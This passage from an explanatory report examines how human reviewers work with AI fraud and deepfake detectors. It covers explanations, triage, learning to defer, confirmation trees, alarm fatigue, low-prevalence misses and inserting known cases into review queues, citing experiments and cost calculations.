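| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with the passages (73%) and the explanation (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. Compared with the passages, the explanation raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. It therefore improves accuracy over the passages only if it is right more than 70% of the time (19/27). ChatGPT's explanations were right slightly more often than that.

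People who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. The explanations came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a newer model's wrong explanations may be more coherent and so harder to recognize.

Arguments for both sides stopped people from following wrong explanations, but they also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could write a plausible case for a false claim. People took longest, at 2.7 minutes, when they saw the passages with the explanation, and they did not do significantly better than with the passages alone.

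*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of such help separately to see which do good and which do harm. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, had people check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Their AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. On those, the assistant was right 60% of the time and unaided people 69%.

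Only one of the nine versions of the assistant made people more accurate. It showed search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, and people using it were right on 73% of the sentences. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and stayed about the same (62% to 64%) when it was wrong.

The versions that added reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where the assistant was right, but significantly lowered it where the assistant was wrong. A list of search results without selected quotations had little effect. The useful part of the assistant's work therefore seems to be finding the relevant passage.

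The researchers tested nine versions, so one good result (p = 0.023) could be luck. The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer helped, and a display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Experienced fraud reviewers may also gain less from such help than new ones.

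Before this change, the researchers had accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority vote of people who had seen quotations. This was right on 91.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

Professionals may look for their own evidence whatever the display shows. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that analysts who work out whether the same offender committed several crimes often checked the AI's suggestions with their usual methods. It recommends building those methods into the software.

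### When checking is easier than starting over

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. This fits most of the results above. Nobody can check whether the word "my" makes a hotel review fake. A fraud analyst told that an unusual delivery address raised the score still has to review the payment to find out whether the address is suspicious. However, a quotation from a reliable web page can settle a factual claim in seconds.

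The condition that best fits the evidence is that help works when checking it is easier than redoing the task. Suppose a full review takes *T* minutes, checking the detector's evidence takes *c* minutes, and the evidence holds up with probability *p*. If the reviewer has to start from scratch whenever it doesn't hold up, checking saves time on average only when:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T* < *T*, which means *c* < *pT*

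If a full review takes 20 minutes and 78% of the evidence holds up, checking the evidence must take less than about 16 minutes to save time. If only 15% holds up, as with the insurer's flags, it must take less than 3 minutes. The check can take longer and still save time when a failed check is enough to clear the claim, because the reviewer then doesn't need to do a full review.

Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's argument, arguing that information can improve decisions without helping people verify any single answer, for example by warning them that a model is unreliable. The game-show experiment supports this, since people who knew that the AI was usually wrong avoided the harm it did to other participants. Fok and Weld's condition therefore applies to help with individual cases, while reviewers can use an accuracy figure to judge how far to trust the detector in general.

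People may skip even an easy check. The Greek teachers had the correct answers in front of them and still left much of a wrong mark uncorrected. A display can make the check harder to skip by leaving out the verdict, as the successful version in the Google DeepMind study did.

The evidence an office can show also depends on how its detector works. A detector that compares claims with other records can put two claims with the same repair invoice side by side, and the reviewer can see the problem at once. A detector that scores the wording of a statement can only highlight words, and a reviewer has no practical way to check whether those words mean that the driver lied.

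## Which cases should a person decide?

Reviewers struggle to spot a detector's mistakes, no matter when or how they see its output. An office can avoid relying on them to do this by giving them only the cases they are likely to judge better than the detector. The insurer in the earlier example uses this approach, called triage, when it pays unflagged claims without review.

### Learning when to pass a case on

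The simplest rule, which computer scientists call rejection learning, uses only the detector's confidence. Software settles a claim that scores 3% or 97%, and a claim near 50% goes to a person. The rule doesn't account for what the person can do. Suppose two claims score 50%, but only one includes a repair invoice that the reviewer can check with the garage. The reviewer will probably beat the detector on that claim but may only guess at the other, a short statement with nothing to check.

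Learning to defer takes the reviewer into account. A program estimates from past decisions how often reviewers go wrong on different kinds of case, and it passes a case on only if their errors should cost less than the detector's. In an office with several reviewers, the program can also choose who gets the case, by estimating for each of them:

expected cost = *P*(misses a fraud) + *λ* × *P*(refuses an honest applicant)

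Here *λ* is the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a missed fraud.

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on a million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. About 1.1% of them were fraudulent, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which used the same data. The detector caught 57.9% of the frauds when the researchers let it wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants.

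Because no suitable public record of fraud analysts' decisions existed, the researchers simulated 50 analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on the detector's score. Some relied heavily on the score, some used only a few details, and some were more likely to refuse honest applicants aged 50 or over. Each could handle only a limited number of applications per batch, and in some runs half the team was absent.

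In every run, the software refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores. Analysts decided the next 20% or 50%, and the software accepted the rest. The table gives the weighted total of errors, with one missed fraud as the unit, for random assignment and for a program that planned each batch using its estimates of the analysts' errors.

| Team of simulated analysts | Detector alone | Random assignment | Learned assignment |
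|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 918 | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard analysts only | 918 | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Analysts who lean on the score | 918 | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Analysts who use few details | 918 | 752–766 | 737–755 |

In the mixed team, analysts reduced the cost of errors by about 18%, but learning who should get each case did not help. Alves and colleagues suspect that the program had too few examples of fraud to estimate each analyst's errors. A real office would have the same problem. If 50 reviewers share 10,000 flags and 15% of the flags are correct, each reviewer sees only 30 frauds. The program did better when the analysts were easy to predict, for example because they mostly followed the score.

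With the mixed team and random assignment, the cost was also about the same whether analysts reviewed 20% or 50% of applications, because the additional ones had low scores and few were fraudulent. An office short of reviewers therefore loses little by reviewing the highest-scoring cases first and stopping early, provided the scores rank cases well.

The 18% gain depends on how the researchers programmed the simulated analysts, and Alves and colleagues warn that these cannot replace real ones. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes a later, more practical version of the method. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case and plans assignments around each person's workload, but its tests also used simulated analysts.

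### Comparing people with the detector at each score

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a simpler way to settle who should decide and tested it with people. Their method needs one measurement, *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people judge correctly when they see a calibrated score of *x*.

The detector's own accuracy follows from the score. If a calibrated detector gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, accepting the statement is right 90% of the time. If the score is 20%, rejecting it is right 80% of the time. In general, the detector's accuracy is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, so a person should decide only when:

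*V*(*x*) ≥ max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

A reviewer who used the score sensibly would always meet this condition, because they could match the detector by copying it. An office doesn't need to know why reviewers fall short, because distrust, overconfidence and lack of effort all lower *V*(*x*), which it can measure. But it must assume that reviewers' accuracy at a given score stays the same when it changes which cases they see.

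The researchers tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements. Annotators had written the statements from Wikipedia pages, and about 65% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of winning another $20. They also saw a calibrated score from GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models and had no web access.

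People who saw GPT-4o's score were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%), but they did well on different statements. When the score was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the model alone could only guess. When the score was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements scored near 100% than on those scored near 50%.

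These results suggest that software should settle the statements with scores below 33% or above 69% and leave the rest to people. In September 2024 the researchers compared this arrangement with four others. About 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
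|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see no score | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything and see one of three scores | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 s |
| Software settles confident cases, people decide the rest without a score | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |
| Software settles confident cases, people decide the rest with the score | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |

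The three-score arrangement is like a traffic light, with red for "likely false", yellow for "uncertain" and green for "likely true". Participants saw each group's average score (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to colours. They did as well with three scores as with exact ones, which suggests that an office can use a much simpler display without losing accuracy.

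Dividing the statements between software and people helped more than showing people the score. Once software had decided the cases it was confident about, people were about as accurate on the rest with or without a score. The best arrangement was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the score, and it took less than half the time. People also improved on the software, since this arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone.

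Four of the five predictions were within about a point of the measured result. The largest error, 1.6 points, was for people who saw no score. Agarwal and colleagues think people also find the statements the model is confident about somewhat easier, which would break the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the score they see. The error did not change which arrangement was best.

Correcting people's excessive faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the model's score. The radiologists described earlier had the opposite problem, giving the AI too little weight but judging their own information well. Amateurs may overrate themselves while professionals distrust outside advice, so a display that improves one group's decisions may not help the other.

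### What a better model leaves for people

The share of cases that people should decide shrinks as the detector improves. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the same statements, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models that summer, with web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
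| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split between software and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain of the best split over the model alone (before rounding) | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would hardly improve accuracy, because most of those statements have scores near 33% or 69%, where people are barely better than the model. Showing people every statement would now lower accuracy by 3.4 points compared with using the model alone. The same calculation for GPT-4o showed a slight gain.

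The figures for Sol are predictions, because the researchers combined its scores with the *V*(*x*) they had measured in 2024 instead of running a new experiment. The true gain from people may be even smaller. GPT-4o had no web access, so people could find information online that it lacked. Sol has already searched the web, and a person who reads the same pages may be just as unsure. But people might trust a newer model more and make better use of its scores.

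The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. When an office calculates its own split, mistakes in its records make a good detector look worse and can lead the office to send too many cases to people.

Fraud reviewers who can ring a garage or ask for photographs can get information that the detector lacks, so their *V*(*x*) should be higher. An office would have to measure it by testing its own reviewers on its own cases, with enough time to make these checks.

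### Videos on which people beat detectors

Dividing cases by score works only if a detector is more accurate when it is more confident, and on some videos it isn't. In early 2025 a US judge sent researchers at Northwestern University a video of himself chopping wood and asked them to make a deepfake of it. They swapped in other people's faces, and detection programs failed to recognise the fakes. The camera moved and zoomed, and the judge's face was often small or partly hidden, unlike the faces in the videos researchers normally use to test detectors.

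*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) followed this up with 95 detectors and 200 people. Half the people judged clips from a standard test collection, made from YouTube videos in which the face is usually clear. The others judged videos that volunteers recorded at home, mostly on phones, while doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. Each collection had 500 real and 500 fake videos, and each person judged 60.

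| Who judged | YouTube videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

People were far better than the detectors on the home videos. Choosing the best detector instead of an average one would probably not have helped an office much, because nearly all of them scored close to 50% on these videos. The detectors' confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers, averaging 0.82 when they were right and 0.80 when they were wrong on a scale from 0.5 to 1. People's confidence was 0.90 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong, so asking a person how sure they are would be a better way to decide which home videos need another look.

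People and detectors also made different mistakes. When people's combined judgement was confidently wrong, it had usually taken a fake video for a real one, while the detectors' confident mistakes were real videos marked as fake. The two were never confidently wrong about the same video, so averaging their judgements removed all the confident mistakes. However, averaging did not raise accuracy on home videos above what people achieved without the detectors. It also takes a lot of labour, since the combined human judgement drew on about six people per video.

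In other comparisons, whether people or detectors did better depended on the kind of material. The detector beat individual people in the deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues, but the videos came from the contest it had won. The University of Florida (2026) reports that programs were up to 97% accurate on still pictures of faces, while people did no better than chance. On video, the programs did no better than chance, and people were right about two-thirds of the time.

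People's advantage over detectors on video may not last. In *DF26* (2026), student volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes in a new collection, compared with 69.8% and 74.5% in two others, though they did equally well on the real videos in all three. But detectors may not be able to take over. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), none of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of fakes when set to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos.

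Suppose a newsroom screens 1,000 videos with such a detector and 100 are fake. The detector catches 15 fakes and flags 9 real videos. Of the 976 videos it does not flag, 85 are fake, or 8.7%, compared with 10% before the screening. Journalists could use the flags to decide which videos to check first, but they would be wrong to treat the unflagged videos as verified.

### Two reviewers and a detector

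People and detectors that make different mistakes can correct each other if neither influences the other. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to do this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person judges the case without seeing the detector's verdict. If the person and the detector agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the detector's verdict, breaks the tie.

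The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing collections by pairing people who had judged the same cases unaided. They compared the results with the accuracy of people who had received the detector's advice.

| Task | Gain over giving people advice | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 6.7 points | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 points | 38% |
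| Skin cancer, 24 cases | 4.7 points | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 points | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 cases | 3.3 points | 33% |
| True or false headlines | 3.0 points | 48% |
| Bowel lesions, experts | 2.2 points | 20% |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 2.2 points | 22% |
| Bowel lesions, non-experts | 1.1 points | 25% |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | 0.3 points | 30% |

The confirmation tree did better on every task, although the differences for headlines, beer reviews, non-experts judging bowel lesions and the smaller skin-cancer collection could be due to chance. It needs 1.2 to 1.5 people per case on average, while an advice workflow needs one. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled people as tie-breakers, since tie-breakers would see only the disputed cases.

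The gain comes from how the two methods settle disagreements between the person and the detector. When the detector was right and the person was wrong, people who received its advice switched to the right answer only 34% of the time, but the tree's tie-breaker chose it 71% of the time. When the detector was wrong and the person was right, advised people kept their answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers supported it only 47% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the detectors were right on 77% of cases.

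The tree's accuracy depends on how well people do alone. If the detector is right with probability *d*, each person is right with probability *h*, and they all make their mistakes independently, the accuracy is:

*hd* + *h*(1 − *d*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*dh*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the detector are both right. The others cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If the detector is right 80% of the time and reviewers 70%, their combined accuracy is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%, better than either alone. But people judging lies in the laboratory are right only 54% of the time on average. With reviewers at that level, combined accuracy is 43.2% + 5.8% + 19.9% = 68.9%, which is 11 points worse than the detector alone.

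The point at which people start to help has a simple form. The tree overrules the detector only when both people disagree with it, so it beats the detector when they are both right against a wrong verdict more often than they are both wrong against a right one:

(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *d* / (1 − *d*)

Reviewers must be right more than two-thirds of the time if the detector is 80% accurate, and about 72% of the time if it is 87% accurate. In practice they may need to do better, because people and detectors often fail on the same cases, as the tie-breakers' 47% suggests.

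The tree fails on the hotel reviews from Lai and Tan's experiment, which people alone judged barely better than chance. It beat people who saw only the detector's label, but it was 6 points less accurate than people who also knew how accurate the detector was, and 4 points less accurate than people who saw the label and a heatmap. An office whose reviewers have only a statement to read has the same problem, and adding a second reviewer won't solve it.

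The tree can also do harm if an office applies it only to flagged claims, because the detector's vote is then "deceptive" in every case. Suppose the insurer's reviewers judge the 585 flagged claims and are right 70% of the time on both honest and fraudulent ones. With one reviewer per claim, the insurer would catch 63 of the 90 frauds and refuse about 149 of the 495 honest claimants. Under the tree, a second reviewer must also clear any claimant the first one clears, so the insurer would catch 82 frauds but refuse 252 honest claimants.

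The insurer could instead require two reviewers to agree before it refuses a claim. If their mistakes are independent, only about 45 honest claimants would be refused, but the insurer would catch just 44 frauds. A tie-breaking rule favours either the insurer or the claimant, and an office should choose it with that in mind.

### Letting software clear a case but not accuse anyone

Most of these results count a missed fraud and a false accusation as one error each. An office that cares about the difference can put a cost on each error and compare three options for a claim whose calibrated chance of fraud is *x*:

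- Paying it automatically costs *xM*, where *M* is the cost of a missed fraud.
- Refusing it automatically costs (1 − *x*)*R*, where *R* is the cost of a wrongful refusal.
- Reviewing it costs *K* + *xmM* + (1 − *x*)*rR*, where *K* is the cost of the review, *m* the share of frauds the reviewer misses and *r* the share of honest claims the reviewer refuses.

Suppose a missed fraud costs £2,000 and a review costs £40. The cheapest option then depends on the reviewer and on how much harm a wrongful refusal does:

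| Reviewer | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Pay automatically below | Refuse automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 10% of frauds and 10% of honest claims | £2,000 | 12% | 88% |
| Wrong on 10% of frauds and 10% of honest claims | £10,000 | 37% | 97% |
| Wrong on 53% of frauds and 39% of honest claims, as in the laboratory | £2,000 | 48% | 52% |

When wrongful refusals cost more, the insurer should refuse almost no claims automatically. It should also pay more claims without review, because reviewers refuse some honest claimants too. Reviewers who judge claims as poorly as people judge lies in the laboratory are worth consulting only on claims that are about equally likely to be honest or fraudulent.

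Many offices follow a simpler rule that lets software clear a case but allows only a person to decide against someone. Alves and colleagues describe this as common practice in fraud detection, where a model raises alerts, analysts decide them, and the system accepts everything else. European law also requires human oversight of some high-risk systems.

The rule has little downside when fraud is rare, because few claims are certain enough to refuse automatically. The simulated bank shows the danger of dropping it. In 10,000 applications, about 110 would be fraudulent. The detector would catch about 64 of them and flag about 495 honest applicants, so nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged would be honest. Yet the researchers' triage refused the highest-scoring 5% without review. That was reasonable only because their formula treated a missed fraud as about 19 times as bad as a wrongful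 refusal. They derived this weight from the 5% false-alarm target, not from an estimate of the harm of being refused a bank account, which they recognise can seriously affect a person's life.

Some reasons to involve a person, such as accountability, are also hard to express as a cost. Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree preserves accountability because at least one person has independently chosen every final answer. An applicant may also have a good explanation for something that looks suspicious, and a person needs to hear it.

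These reasons apply much more strongly to accusations than to clearances, since an honest claimant who receives the money has nothing to contest. They don't justify sending every case to a person, which was 2.6 points less accurate than the best split between people and software in the fact-checking experiment. If software settled only the statements it confidently classified as true and people decided all possible rejections, accuracy should fall between those two results.

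Flags still harm honest claimants under this rule, because they have to wait while a reviewer checks them, even if the reviewer then approves their claims. Some groups also wait more often than others. The simulated bank's detector wrongly flagged applicants aged 50 or over about three times as often as younger ones. The simulated analysts did not correct this when cases were assigned to them at random, but the researchers had programmed most of them to be at least as unfair as the detector.

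Automatic clearance also makes missed fraud hard to find, because nobody checks the claims it clears. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a decision system come from the system itself. The insurer could review a random sample of the claims it pays automatically, but only 10 of those 9,415 claims are fraudulent, so it would have to review about 4,700 to find five. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would need fewer reviews, since missed frauds are more likely to be there, but it would miss a new kind of fraud that the detector scores near zero.

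## How can reviewers stay accurate when most flags are false alarms?

If only a person may refuse a claim, every false alarm goes to a reviewer. At the insurer in the earlier example, 85% of the flagged claims are honest. Psychologists have found that people judge differently when what they are looking for is rare, but nearly all their evidence comes from other kinds of work.

### Alarms that are usually false

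People who hear many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly and less often. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to setting alarm thresholds very low so that few dangerous events go unnoticed. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators stop trusting them.

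Hospitals have the same problem. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff silence, disable or ignore them. The insurer's 85% falls within this range. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reviews research in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

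More false alarms don't always make people respond less. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warnings from both the more and the less reliable systems. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

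A fraud reviewer can't silence a flag, because somebody has to close the case. A cry-wolf effect would therefore probably show up as quick clearances, which are hard to tell from efficient work when most flags should be cleared.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when no alarm is involved. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

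Professionals also miss more targets at work when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists read them as ordinary cases, and about 1% of the scans they saw in that period showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that were missed in the clinic.

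The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present (Hedges' *g* = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift in willingness may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies. Professionals were affected about as much as novices.

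Some of this caution is sensible. Suppose *L* is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is fraudulent than if it is honest. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should refuse the claim only when:

*L* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*R* / *M*)

Here *b* is the share of frauds in the reviewer's queue, *R* is the cost of a wrongful refusal and *M* is the cost of a missed fraud. If the two errors cost the same, the evidence must favour fraud by more than 1 to 1 when half the claims are fraudulent, by 5.5 to 1 in the insurer's queue, and by 99 to 1 when 1% are fraudulent. Reviewers are too cautious when a missed fraud costs more than a wrongful refusal and they don't allow for the difference.

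The detector also changes how often reviewers see fraud. Only 1% of all claims are fraudulent, but 15% of flagged claims are, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker among flagged claims than in a search of every claim. It should be strongest among unflagged claims, of which about one in a thousand is fraudulent. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports a related fear among bank leaders and industry observers that bored staff will overlook the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

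The rarity of each type of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A fraud reviewer who often sees inflated repair bills might likewise overlook a rare staged accident.

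### Widening the idea of fraud

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple dots blue. The effect remained when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent.

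Levari and colleagues found the same effect in judgements closer to a fraud reviewer's. They asked people to act as members of an ethics board and decide on 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. By analogy, if a detector or a change in the law removed most crude frauds from the queue, reviewers might start to see fraud in vague statements they used to accept.

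So rarity makes people find fewer targets in one set of experiments and more in the other. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the difference depends on whether people learn if they were right. Participants judged whether dots were blue, with and without feedback after each answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it.

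Lyu and colleagues explain the result by what people notice about their own answers. Without feedback, people notice only that they keep answering "no", and may compensate by answering "yes" more often. Feedback lets them see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious.

Fraud reviewers rarely get prompt feedback, so the dot experiments suggest they might widen their idea of fraud over time. But this widening doesn't appear in every task. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people without feedback neither became more cautious nor reliably widened the category. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that the widening seems to occur in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also cite later work by Levari in which showing a wider range of examples of the rare category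 reduced or removed the effect.

### How much of this comes from fraud or disinformation work?

None of these experiments used fraud claims or news. The cry-wolf evidence comes from hospitals, vehicles and industrial alarms, the low-prevalence evidence mostly from images, and the evidence on widening categories from dots, faces and research proposals. The closest to fraud is an experiment by Papesh and colleagues, which Caruso and colleagues describe. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person, a task similar to checking passports. They missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback.

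The online retailer's fraud analysts approved most payments even in a test where half were fraudulent. This is a hint, but there were only three analysts, and nobody varied the share of fraud to test its effect.

The nearest research on disinformation concerns ordinary readers. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, tested whether people's intuitions adapt to the mix of true and false content they meet, and concludes that believing a false story can be a by-product of a sensible adaptation to mostly true news. Children seem to adapt too. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, found that children aged four to seven checked a new claim more thoroughly after hearing a larger share of false statements. Neither study shows how a professional fact-checker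 would respond to a queue of mostly wrong flags.

### Raising the threshold

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to flag fewer claims. Suppose the insurer raises its threshold so that the detector catches 70% of frauds instead of 90% and flags 1% of honest claims instead of 5%:

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 585 | 169 |
| Frauds flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Honest claims flagged | 495 | 99 |
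| Precision | 15% | 41% |
| Frauds with no flag | 10 | 30 |

The higher threshold spares 396 honest claimants a review but misses 20 more frauds, so 4.8% of the 416 claims that lose their flags are fraudulent. In the earlier calculation, which treated both kinds of error as equally serious, a careful reviewer became worth consulting at a fraud rate of 12%, so on those figures the insurer should drop these flags.

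The change might also make reviewers more alert, because 41% of the cases in their queue would be frauds, up from 15%. To make up for the 20 lost frauds, they would have to catch flagged frauds at 1.29 times their old rate (90/70). If they improved as much as the radiologists did between the clinic and the laboratory, from finding 70% to finding 88%, they would catch 62 frauds, compared with 63 before the change. That assumption is optimistic, because the radiologists' improvement came with a much larger jump in prevalence, from 1% to 50%.

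A higher threshold therefore probably means somewhat more missed fraud, far less work, and fewer innocent people under suspicion. To reduce false alarms without missing more fraud, the office needs a detector that ranks claims better.

### Inserting cases with known answers

At airports, threat image projection software places a stored picture of a gun or bomb in the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that the item was not real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three purposes: making threats less rare, giving screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measuring their performance.

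Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding displays that contain a target helps students find rare letters. In their fourth experiment, each of two target letters appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a target in each raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. The added displays helped even when they looked like the others and gave no feedback, so Becker and colleagues think they work mainly by making targets seem more common.

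The gain depended on what the researchers inserted. Detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that never appeared in the extra displays did not improve. An insurer that inserted only old cases of inflated repair bills might therefore get better at finding inflated repair bills and nothing else, and it can't insert examples of a scheme that nobody has discovered yet.

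Evidence from realistic screening is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, but the performance data are classified. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

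That side effect is a serious concern in fraud work because many honest claims look suspicious, whereas the students almost never mistook one letter for another. Reviewers who expect more fraud may catch more of it but also refuse more honest people. An office should therefore insert both known frauds and honest claims that once looked suspicious into the review queue, then count missed frauds and wrongly refused claims.

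Inserted cases are more clearly useful for measuring reviewers' accuracy, because the office knows the right answers. Evans and colleagues suggest using them to audit radiologists. A reviewer who misses 30% of frauds would need to see about 80 inserted ones before the office could estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points either way, so a small office would do better to measure the team than to rank individuals. The office has to give the inserted claims fictional names and make sure nobody acts on the results, as Evans and colleagues did with their scans.

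### Telling reviewers how they did

Prompt feedback can make people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, people who learned the answer after every case became more reluctant to report a target than people who got no feedback. Most of the feedback confirms that no target was present, which teaches them not to expect one.

Summaries after a batch of cases may avoid this problem. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable shift with them, although the estimate came from a single publication. The content of the summaries also matters. They describe an experiment on mammograms in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many cancers. An office shouldn't deceive its staff, but it could give each reviewer accurate monthly figures, with missed frauds and wrongful refusals counted separately. A single figure for overall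 accuracy would reward reviewers for clearing every case, because most flags are false alarms.

Getting the figures is harder. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) notes that reliable fraud labels depend on later investigations, which take weeks to months and cover only some cases. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that when a bank's system misses a fraudulent payment, the bank learns of it only if a customer reports it, and customers differ in how they report fraud.

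Insurers get less feedback on their mistakes than card issuers do. A cardholder has a reason to report a stolen card, but a driver who lied about an accident won't tell the insurer that it approved a false claim. A driver whose honest claim was refused may complain or give up. Reviewers therefore hear about wrong refusals mostly from claimants who persist, and a reviewer who clears too many fraudulent claims may hear nothing about it.

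### When reviewers' verdicts train the detector

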